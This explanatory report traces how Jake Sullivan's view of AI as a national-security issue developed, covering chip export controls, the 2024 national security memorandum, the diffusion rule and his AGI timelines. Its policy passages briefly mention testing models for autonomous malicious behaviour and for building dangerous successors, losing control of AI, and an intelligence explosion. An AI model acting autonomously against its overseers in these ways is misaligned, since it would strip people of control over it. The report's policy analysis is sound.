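# How Jake Sullivan's view of AI as a national-security issue has developed since 2022

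## What did Sullivan want chip controls to achieve, and did the aim change?

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. He had earlier advised Biden on national security when Biden was vice president and held a senior post in Hillary Clinton's State Department. He now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. In 2022 he described artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several technologies in which the United States had to lead China. By 2025 he was calling AI the country's greatest geopolitical challenge, and in 2026 he wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field, and about people losing control of such systems.

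As national security adviser, Sullivan briefed the president on foreign and military affairs and coordinated the National Security Council, where State, Defense, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies work out a common policy. He ran no department, but this role let him drive policies that only the Commerce Department had the legal power to issue. The best known of these were export controls on advanced computer chips bound for China. Export controls are government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers.

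Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that do many of these calculations at once. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so a chip's usefulness for training depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. People in the field call the total computing power "compute". In 2022 the American company Nvidia designed the leading chips for this work, and Chinese factories could not match them.

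### The speech of September 2022

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan addressed a Washington think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In the White House's published text, he argued that a small share of technologies would decide most of the country's success, and he named three families: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He listed AI under computing, after microelectronics and quantum information systems. He called leadership in each family "a national security imperative", so AI ranked no higher than gene editing or clean hydrogen.

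Later in the speech, Sullivan dropped Washington's long-standing approach to export controls, which he called a "sliding scale". Under that approach, it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of a competitor, so the limit on sales could rise as American products improved. For technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He did not mention AI in that passage. He also drew a lesson from the sanctions on Russia, which by his account had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be used not only for prevention but also to harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time.

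Sullivan worried that rivals would steal American technology and turn it "against us or their own people". He did not mention dangers from AI itself, such as accidents or systems that escape their makers' control.

Two later accounts give more evidence of Sullivan's early views than one speech about competition can. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview from January 2026, Tina Nguyen reports that in 2022 Sullivan convened a planning exercise in the Situation Room on an AI arms race with China. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly included the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The results are classified. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says that before ChatGPT's release in late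 2022, his team was convinced that "AI was going to transform basically everything" and that compute was central to an advantage in it.

That is hindsight, but his staffing supports it. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the controls to a group of analysts who had been writing about AI and chips before Biden took office. Several came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and another from a commission on AI set up by Congress. By 2021 they were in the administration, and with Sullivan's backing they turned their proposals into a plan, which Biden approved by early 2022. The public speech gave AI less prominence than the plan did.

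### How the rules caught one chip and missed another

Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100, which was nearing full production. In August 2022, after China held large military exercises in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The general rule followed on 7 October.

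The Commerce Department's export-control office set out the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip fell under the new category only if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

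Multiplying by bit length puts operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying either figure in trillions by its number of bits gives 4,992. (The sheet also lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the Bureau told companies to ignore that shortcut.) The chip's link runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore exceeded the processing threshold by 4 per cent and exactly met the threshold for the link, so officials very likely chose the numbers with this chip in mind.

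Exporters needed a licence for any chip over both thresholds, and the Bureau would presume denial. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to chips made in foreign factories with American technology. Without it, a plant in Taiwan could have supplied China freely. Dropping the sliding scale meant that the thresholds stayed fixed while Nvidia's products improved, so the gap between the best American chip and the best chip China could legally buy would widen every year.

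Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers with a link slower than 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau restricted only chips that met both its link-speed and processing-power conditions, so the slower link made the A800 legal to sell to China. A slower link is a real handicap when thousands of chips train a model together, but Chinese buyers still got the A100's full processing power. Nvidia did the same with the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

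In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap. It removed the speed of the link as a test, as the National Law Review noted. It kept the processing score, renamed "total processing performance", and left the main threshold at 4,800. The A800 scored 4,992, so the controls now covered it.

The Bureau also anticipated that companies might use more chips that each scored below 4,800, a tactic that the law firm Baker McKenzie identified as a target of the change. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. According to Export Compliance Daily, the weaker tier included chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The aim was to catch chips below the old threshold that were, in the Bureau's words, "still useful for training advanced AI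 with military applications".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended licence requirements to more countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. Officials reasoned that a Chinese firm could otherwise set up servers abroad and train its models there.

Officials in the administration disagreed about which chips to restrict. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. Three other agencies and the White House rejected the proposal.

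### Small yard, high fence

Sullivan's slogan for the chip controls was "small yard, high fence", meaning restrict few technologies, but restrict those tightly. He was using it in public by October 2022. Former officials recall him speaking in these terms, and recall Biden telling his team to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" while the rules were being prepared. On economic and technological competition with China more broadly, Biden's instruction was "Go for the jugular."

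Sullivan discussed the chip controls in a speech on international economic policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 April 2023. According to the White House transcript, he described "carefully tailored restrictions" on the most advanced chip technology, based on "straightforward national security concerns". He denied that they amounted to a "technology blockade", Beijing's term. He said they covered a narrow range of technology and a small number of countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. Controls would stay focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance", and ordinary trade would continue. Trade between the United States and China had just set a record.

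Sullivan mentioned AI twice in the speech, which he gave five months after ChatGPT's release, and both times it was one item in a list. He listed it once with quantum computing and synthetic biology as something that semiconductors would make possible, and once with digitization and biotechnology as a force changing the world economy.

Bob Davis, who interviewed Sullivan for The Wire China, told him that a small yard seemed "quite different" from the largest possible lead. The two are compatible, because the yard concerns how many technologies Washington restricts and the lead concerns how far behind it wants China to be in each. Sullivan answered similarly, saying that China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and other commercial products, but that his team did not want to sell it the few kinds that train frontier models if they were just one generation old. His answer depends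 on the restricted technologies having limited uses, but AI has many uses.

### Did the yard grow?

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, pressed this objection in the summer of 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. In his account, defenders of the controls first wanted to deny China advanced military applications, then talked of denying it frontier models when that looked impossible, and most recently talked of making sure that America could run ten times as many AI workers. Labenz said this could look to an ordinary Chinese citizen like an attempt to take away an AI doctor.

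Sullivan replied that the chips are an input to national security advantage whether the use is "exquisite", as in a weapon, or as general as a very powerful AI that helps a country's armed forces and spies across the board. He granted that large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He accepted that the same chips serve science and medicine, but said that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that nobody could enforce a licence for peaceful use only. He said he did not want to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and did not think the controls would do so. When asked where the ten-to-one advantage in AI workers fitted in, he told The Cognitive Revolution "I don't know" and returned to the importance of reaching powerful AI first.

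The documents support Sullivan on one point, that the controls were aimed at AI from the start. In October 2022 the Bureau cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and set its thresholds around AI chips. But the reasons changed. In 2022 officials listed particular uses, including military planning, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance. A year later they emphasized more the models that China could train on such chips and then use to improve its weapons. By 2025 Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI itself would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. On the podcast he added tools of economic coercion to the list.

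Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the military rationale was never the real one, calling it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argues that the Chinese army will get the chips it needs whatever the rules are, so the controls are really about consumer and business uses. Ball is probably right that an army's present needs are small beside those of a whole economy. But his argument weakens Sullivan's 2025 case less, because that case rests on who first builds a very powerful system and would hold even if the Chinese army had all the chips it wanted today. The 2025 case is also broader than the one Sullivan made at Brookings, and the two match only if "the military balance" includes almost anything a very capable AI could do. The Brookings speech looks like the exception. Sullivan's aim was the largest possible lead in 2022 and again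 in 2025, but at Brookings he described the policy in its narrowest form, at a time when Washington was trying to reassure allies and Beijing.

Labenz also compared the chip controls to the United States cutting Japan off from oil before the Second World War. Japan saw its time running out and attacked Pearl Harbor, and Labenz asked whether China might reason the same way if chips are the new oil.

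Sullivan noted that people who argue that chip controls could drive China to war often also say the controls do not work, and that the two claims are in tension. He thought Chinese leaders largely believe their own assurances that domestic chips will catch up, and so are not desperate. A ban on the highest-end chips and the machines that make them is also far narrower than an oil embargo. China restricts exports too, yet nobody predicts that this will drive America to war. Sullivan had seen no sign that Beijing had decided it must fight over chips.

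Sullivan's point about inconsistency doesn't apply to Labenz, who said he expects the controls to work, at least for some years. Sullivan's own position is also in tension, because the more decisive he thinks frontier AI is, the more chips resemble oil. China's response to the chip controls is better evidence for his view. In his 2026 interview, he explained that the small yard was partly a signal of restraint, meant to show Beijing that Washington was choosing not to go further. China responded with limits on germanium and gallium, which he called "quite manageable". But that was when the controls were new, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would act if it came to believe it was losing a race for superintelligence.

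### The rollback he did not expect

Sullivan left office believing that the controls would last. According to The Verge, he told Bloomberg in January 2025 that technology executives "by and large" accepted them, and that he was not worried about Donald Trump cutting deals with companies to loosen them. He had reason to be confident, because Trump's first administration had blocked China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology, and many people in Washington expected his second to be stricter than Biden's.

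The Trump administration at first banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Biden's rules had left legal. In August 2025 it reversed the ban in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Semafor reported that China balked at the H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*). Sullivan told the New York Times, "This decision is nuts" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

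Sullivan opposes selling H200s to China because, he argues, it has enough money, power and talent for frontier AI and lacks only chips. He told The Verge that the H200s would also let companies such as Alibaba and Tencent build data centres abroad and serve Chinese models to the world from American hardware. He dismissed the commercial argument for selling. Nvidia had warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it dearly. It was worth less than $400 billion then, by his recollection, and trillions three years later.

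Supporters of the sale hope that Nvidia will draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers and deprive those companies of the revenue they need to improve. But according to Carnegie's account, Beijing has signalled that it will make customers keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to fill the gaps. Critics of the controls also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025 despite them. Sullivan counters that DeepSeek's own chief executive names chips as his main constraint. Both points can be true, and Sullivan concedes that although the controls have given America a huge advantage in compute, how far this becomes a lasting lead in AI "is yet to be fully written".

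Nguyen asked Sullivan whether his planning exercises had ever included a case in which the industry's interests drove policy. Sullivan said of America rolling back its own controls, "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility." The planners had assumed in every scenario that the controls would continue. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

The most advanced chips are still subject to licence requirements, but exports of the H200 are now permitted. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the administration as ready to return to a "sliding scale", allowing sales of better chips as Huawei's improve. In September 2022, Sullivan had declared that approach over.

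### The Tech High Ground

Sullivan restated his position in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay mainly about industry in the May/June 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. China, he argues, has stopped chasing American inventions and now seeks control of production and of inputs that others cannot do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries. He says America should respond by rebuilding its manufacturing, adapting its armed forces faster, getting other countries to adopt its digital technology, and keeping relations with Beijing stable enough to cooperate. He rejects the idea of a race because, he says, the contest has no finish line.

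The essay keeps much of the 2022 speech, including the same three families of technology. It returns to "small yard, high fence" as "the best approach", with controls on advanced biotechnology equipment and limits on American investment in Chinese quantum computing as further examples. Sullivan writes that relaxing the chip controls would mean "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have. He rejects the charge that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry, saying that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority before anyone in Washington contemplated the controls. This rebuts the idea that the controls gave China the ambition, but he does not address whether they sped up the industry's development by giving Huawei customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia.

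AI's place in Sullivan's argument has changed. His family of computing technologies now consists of semiconductors, quantum information systems and, "especially important, artificial intelligence". In 2022 he justified the lead in chips by calling them foundational, but in 2026 he argues that they supply the compute for a lasting lead in AI, which would speed up progress in almost every other field of science and military power.

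## What did the October 2024 memorandum add?

Sullivan gave a speech devoted to AI in October 2024, when he presented a National Security Memorandum on the subject. He had been working on AI in private at least since the 2022 planning exercise that The Verge reported. He told The Cognitive Revolution that demonstrations of AI early in his time in office "definitely made an impression on me", because watching a language model work affected him differently from hearing about one. He met the heads of the frontier companies, as well as skeptical investors, academics and technologists.

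Anyone relying only on his speeches would therefore date his interest too late. He had already run the exercise when he mentioned AI in passing at Brookings in April 2023, so his public silence about very powerful AI does not show that he had ignored it. The private evidence is also limited, because planners rehearse unlikely events as well as likely ones. Even if the exercise included AGI, that would show only that Sullivan thought the possibility worth preparing for. His recollections also date from after he left office, and he admits he used AI tools much less as national security adviser than he does now.

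### From executive order to memorandum

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad set of instructions on AI. It required national security officials to draft a memorandum on how their agencies should adopt AI and how adversaries might use it, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The White House published the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Its classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries.

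To protect the American lead, Biden made it a national security priority to let foreigners skilled in AI enter and work in the United States. He told his chief of staff's office to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres and for the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. Sullivan said in his speech that the country needed to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years or risk falling behind.

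Foreign spies could undo that lead by stealing what American companies had learned. Biden gave his National Security Council staff and the office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities did enough to detect threats to the AI industry. He also told the foreign-investment screening committee to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other secrets that make a powerful model cheaper to copy. Sullivan said the memorandum made such threats "a top-tier intelligence priority". Biden ordered only a review and recommendations in the published text, though the annex may go further.

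Much of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence director's office had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI systems. The group then had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, partly so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Biden also wanted agencies to share models and computing power, because general-purpose systems cost much more to train and run than the narrow tools agencies had used before.

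The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers on safety testing. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release and tell the developers what it found. Testing was voluntary, so the institute could not make a company hand over a model or delay a release. On a background call the day before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make such commitments binding. According to the White House transcript, an official replied that work with Congress was continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

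Some tests require secrets that a civilian institute cannot share with companies. Biden gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, further training that can bring out abilities the ordinary version lacks. Plans to test for biological and chemical weapons risks were less advanced. Agencies had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the testing for weapons development.

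A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), limits the agencies' own use of AI. It prohibits some uses outright. On the background call, an official gave the examples of using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech and removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other uses are "high-impact", meaning that an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, civil rights or national security. An agency may use AI in these cases only if it weighs the benefits and risks, checks the data, tests the system, trains its users and keeps monitoring the results.

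Biden left office 88 days after publishing the memorandum. The only two dated tasks due before then were setting up the purchasing group and a coordination group of the agencies' chief AI officers. Every deadline for testing models came after Donald Trump took office.

### The dangers Sullivan left out

The memorandum required the AI Safety Institute to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities. This list is the clearest statement of what the administration feared from frontier models. The memorandum also states that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", and its definition of AI safety covers the unintended behaviour of models.

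The memorandum covers much more than Sullivan's 2022 speech, in which he spoke only of rivals misusing American technology. But its orders do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and if a model was dangerous, the institute would only inform the developer and recommend precautions.

Sullivan left most of that list out of his speech. He said the government should test the most advanced systems before release and learn how they might fail, but did not say what the testers would look for. He mentioned nuclear security, biosecurity and cybersecurity together once, as areas where AI would help agencies deal with threats. He did not mention chemical weapons, models that act maliciously on their own, or models that build dangerous successors. He came closest when he summarized the view of experts who expect AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", which he presented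 as a forecast and an opportunity. The dangers he did describe were theft of American technology, Chinese repression and censorship, misinformation, biased systems, and a rival gaining an advantage by deploying AI first.

His audience partly explains the choice. He was speaking at the National Defense University to rising military and intelligence leaders. He wanted them to use AI more, and a list of catastrophes would not have helped persuade them.

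### Three features of AI

Sullivan ranked AI higher than he had two years earlier, when it was one item in a list of technologies. He now said there was "probably no other technology that will be more critical to our national security".

He based this on three features that he thought set AI apart from earlier advances such as nuclear weapons and the internet. One was speed. By 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes spending years in the laboratory on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used AI to predict hundreds of millions of structures. He asked the officers to imagine the same pace in rocketry or stealth.

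The second feature was uncertainty about how AI would progress. Some of the experts Sullivan consulted expected capabilities to grow exponentially, well within the decade, while others thought progress had levelled off or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. He did not choose between them, and said his duty was to make the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum". The memorandum leaned more towards the faster scenarios, stating that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating".

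Preparing for every scenario is hard. More electricity and more skilled immigrants are useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, but two voluntary tests in six months would be very little if progress is fast. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the government should develop rules, standards and tools in advance, then decide when to use them as the technology develops. This is sensible if progress is slow, but if it is fast, officials might have little time to bring a rule into force once they see they need it.

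The third feature was private leadership. The federal government had paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI. Sullivan welcomed the lead this gave America and the saving to taxpayers. Private leadership also meant the government had to persuade companies to cooperate on security and had to buy from them the systems its agencies would depend on.

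Because of that dependence, Sullivan's main warning in the speech was that America could have the best models and still fall behind a competitor that put its own to use sooner. He compared this to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. Chip controls could slow China's development of frontier models, but they could not fix an American agency's failure to use good models.

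### Do safety rules speed adoption?

Sullivan argued that limits on AI would help agencies adopt it faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, meaning that officials who doubt whether a system is safe put off using it. He compared this with the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster by giving people more confidence in them and making equipment compatible. An official on the background call similarly said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow.

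The argument that safeguards speed things up works better for the prohibitions than for the procedures. A short list of banned uses takes an agency little time and makes it easier for a cautious lawyer to approve the rest. Assessments, tests and inventories take staff and weeks, even if they later give the agency more confidence. The drafters knew this, because they told agencies to create waivers for high-impact uses and to balance risk reduction against the need for AI in critical missions. Nobody would need a waiver if safeguards always sped things up. The railway comparison has the same weakness. A better brake lets a driver go faster because it shortens the stopping distance. A reliable test of an AI model might similarly help an agency move faster, but filling in a form does not.

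Later events do not settle the question. In the summer of 2025 Sullivan said that agencies were still too slow, and he blamed the culture of government and legal problems, particularly with classified computers. Clear rules might fix some of the legal problems but would do less to change the culture. Most agencies' own guidance under the memorandum was not due until that April, so it was too early to judge the effect. Trump blamed the rules themselves, writing in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", but he gave no figures.

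Civil-liberties critics worried that the safeguards were too weak. On the background call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One cited a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. He said the institute had warned that commercial models invent facts and raise too many false alarms for national security work, and that their training data may include Americans' personal information from data brokers. Officials answered that agencies must approve each system for its specific mission, that early use would include pilots and experiments, and that a group of government lawyers was examining new legal questions. They added that Biden was restricting adversaries' access to Americans' data. Those restrictions do not limit what U.S. agencies do with the data.

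Another reporter asked about AI targeting and whether the United States would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The officials did not answer the question about a ban, but pointed to a declaration on responsible military use of AI that about 60 countries had joined and to the Pentagon's existing directive on such weapons.

The critics have a point that the memorandum did not create an independent body to check the agencies' decisions. Agencies ran their own waiver processes and sent their inventories of high-impact uses to their own heads and the national security adviser. Biden did give a part in oversight to privacy and civil-liberties officials inside the agencies.

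### The diffusion rule

In the speech, Sullivan previewed "a new global approach to AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI systems and chips to other countries. He wanted to protect the most advanced technology while helping other countries build on American AI before they committed to Chinese suppliers, since switching later would be expensive.

The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced models, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The research firm Kharon describes the rule as a worldwide system with three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few limits, most other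 countries faced caps unless the buyers met American security standards, and China could buy almost none.

This strained Sullivan's idea of a small yard. The restricted technologies were still few, but much of the world now needed American permission to buy chips in quantity. At Brookings, he had said that the controls concerned a small number of countries. One reason for the wider controls was that chips sold elsewhere could end up in China. Sullivan gave another when The Cognitive Revolution asked him about Trump's chip deals in the Gulf. He supported sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under strict security standards, but wanted to limit the number of chips so that most computing power, and the leading training runs, stayed in the United States. He said America had long depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for compute.

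A cap also gives a friendly country a reason to consider Chinese chips, the outcome Sullivan wanted to avoid. The risk was probably modest in the short term because, by his account, China could not make enough chips to equip many data centres abroad.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The department sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department formally repealed the rule late that year, as Gayed reported on 2 December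 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

New, narrower restrictions now serve part of the rule's purpose. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. Licences are also necessary for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

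### What remains in 2026

The memorandum remained in effect after Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day in office. In the summer of 2025, Sullivan said the new administration had still not discarded it. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum "and associated guidance".

Analysts disagree about how much changed in substance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious administration, but he compares NSPM-11 with Trump's earlier hands-off approach, not with Biden's memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change.

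Horowitz is right about adoption. Like Biden, Trump orders agencies to obtain the best models quickly, expand their computing power and help AI companies resist theft. Agencies must still test their systems, and commanders remain responsible for how they use AI. Trump also requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and prioritizes research on both. Horowitz's co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new policy requires speed and safeguards together. In 2024, Sullivan had made much the same case for pursuing both.

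The larger changes concern who tests the models and what the testers look for. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that Biden sent frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump brings testing inside the national security agencies. Trump's published text drops Biden's section on international norms and does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI that builds other AI, although a classified annex may cover these weapons and AI systems. He replaces the framework's detailed categories with general bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, calls such assurances "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

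In January 2026 Sullivan told The Verge that the Trump administration had "largely abandoned the safety agenda", though he praised its work on biological risks. Some of that agenda has since returned. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up assessments of frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, as they did under Biden.

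## What did he warn of in January 2025, and how soon does he expect AGI?

On 13 January 2025, a week before Sullivan left office, a reporter at the White House asked him what he considered the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. Sullivan said he could point to possible Chinese aggression or to Russia. But according to the transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), he called "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world the most consequential thing then happening.

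News stories such as the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) shortened Sullivan's answer to AI being the greatest threat. That was fair given the question, but his answer was broader. He said AI would work either for America or against it, and he hoped the next administration would see both a challenge and an opportunity. He said he feared that China would determine AI's future. To prevent that, he said, America had to stay ahead and "shape the rules of the road".

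Sullivan had opened the briefing with a long review of Biden's four years, in which he mentioned AI once, alongside biotechnology and quantum technology. He singled it out only when a reporter asked for his own view. The review was meant to present the president's record, so his unscripted answer is probably the better guide to what Sullivan himself thought.

### The Axios interview

Sullivan telephoned the news site Axios with three days left in the job, and it published the interview on 18 January. *Behind the Curtain* introduced the interview as a chilling and "catastrophic" warning. Axios put "catastrophic" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in any of the sentences it quotes from him.

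Sullivan's quoted words are milder. He said failure could be "dramatically negative", and his examples were the spread of extremely powerful and lethal weapons to many more people, "massive disruption and dislocation of jobs", and "an avalanche of misinformation". The weapons and misinformation would come from people misusing AI, and the job losses from AI working as intended. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He believed America could seize the opportunities if it managed the risks.

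The reporters wrote in their own voice that the AI race made the Manhattan Project "seem tiny" and that the stakes were potentially existential. They paraphrased Sullivan as thinking that the world needed rules for "potentially God-like powers" and that there was a danger of unleashing something with capabilities nobody had prepared for. He may well have said something similar, but anyone who cites the interview as proof that he feared losing control of AI is relying on the reporters' wording.

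Sullivan was most specific about the companies, expecting "a new model of relationship" between them and the government because private firms now held so much capability. He said this might mean regulation with some public support or "something more ambitious than that", but he did not choose between the two.

Sullivan also responded to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump's transition team and had described his own talks with the Biden administration as "absolutely horrifying". Andreessen feared that officials would keep AI in the hands of a few large companies under government control and stifle startups. Sullivan remembered a calmer conversation, in which Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should consider not only downside risk but also whether the world's AI applications ran on American technology or another country's. Sullivan called this "a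 very fair point".

Sullivan could easily concede this, since he had argued in October 2024 that other countries should build on American AI. The diffusion rule, published three days before the interview, was a harder matter. At the briefing, Sullivan had said his team spent nearly a year on it. Andreessen's point bears on where they set the caps on chip sales, but Sullivan did not say it had changed his mind about them.

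### A "distinct possibility"

Sullivan did not tell Axios when he expected AGI, but he discussed the timing in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution released on 9 August 2025. When Nathan Labenz asked how firmly he expected AGI soon, Sullivan said that transformative AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that governments had to make policy on that basis. But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because "super smart people" disagreed about how much still had to happen first.

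This resembles the range of forecasts in his October 2024 speech, with dates added. He gave no probability, and a "distinct possibility" could mean one chance in ten or nearly one in two. A government might take some precautions if it believed the lower figure, but it would reorganize its budget if it believed the higher one.

Labenz then raised *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. The crucial step is an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had read the scenario, shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it totally credible and others less so.

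Even if *AI 2027* had the direction right, Sullivan said, officials would prepare best by working on concrete problems that already existed, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than concentrating on the extreme case. They would develop tools and habits that would later help them with the larger dangers.

Labenz objected that this depends on having enough time, and Sullivan's view of Congress strengthens the objection. Sullivan expected legislators to act only after real harm, whether a catastrophe on the scale of 9/11 or a series of shocks such as job losses in key industries. He admitted that this meant "playing catchup". If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, it might be over before Congress acted.

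He was clearer about who should reach AGI first, saying "I would like to see The United States win that race." Labenz asked whether America and China would both have to give up seeking "strategic dominance", because each would otherwise expect the other to pursue it. Sullivan conceded that his answer would sound evasive. He thought it too soon for declarations either way, and said that some ambiguity was manageable. For now he wanted America to stay ahead, prevent any other country from gaining capabilities that America couldn't defend against, and keep talking to Beijing.

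A country can reasonably hold these aims, but it is hard for two countries to hold them at once. If China also refuses to tolerate a rival with overwhelming capabilities, Beijing will become more alarmed as the American lead grows. Ambiguity can delay that conflict only while neither country is close to an overwhelming lead.

### The eight worlds

In January 2026 Sullivan published a method for planning without a date. His co-author, Tal Feldman, was a law student at Yale who had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, argue that most confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions about the future. They bring these out with three questions:

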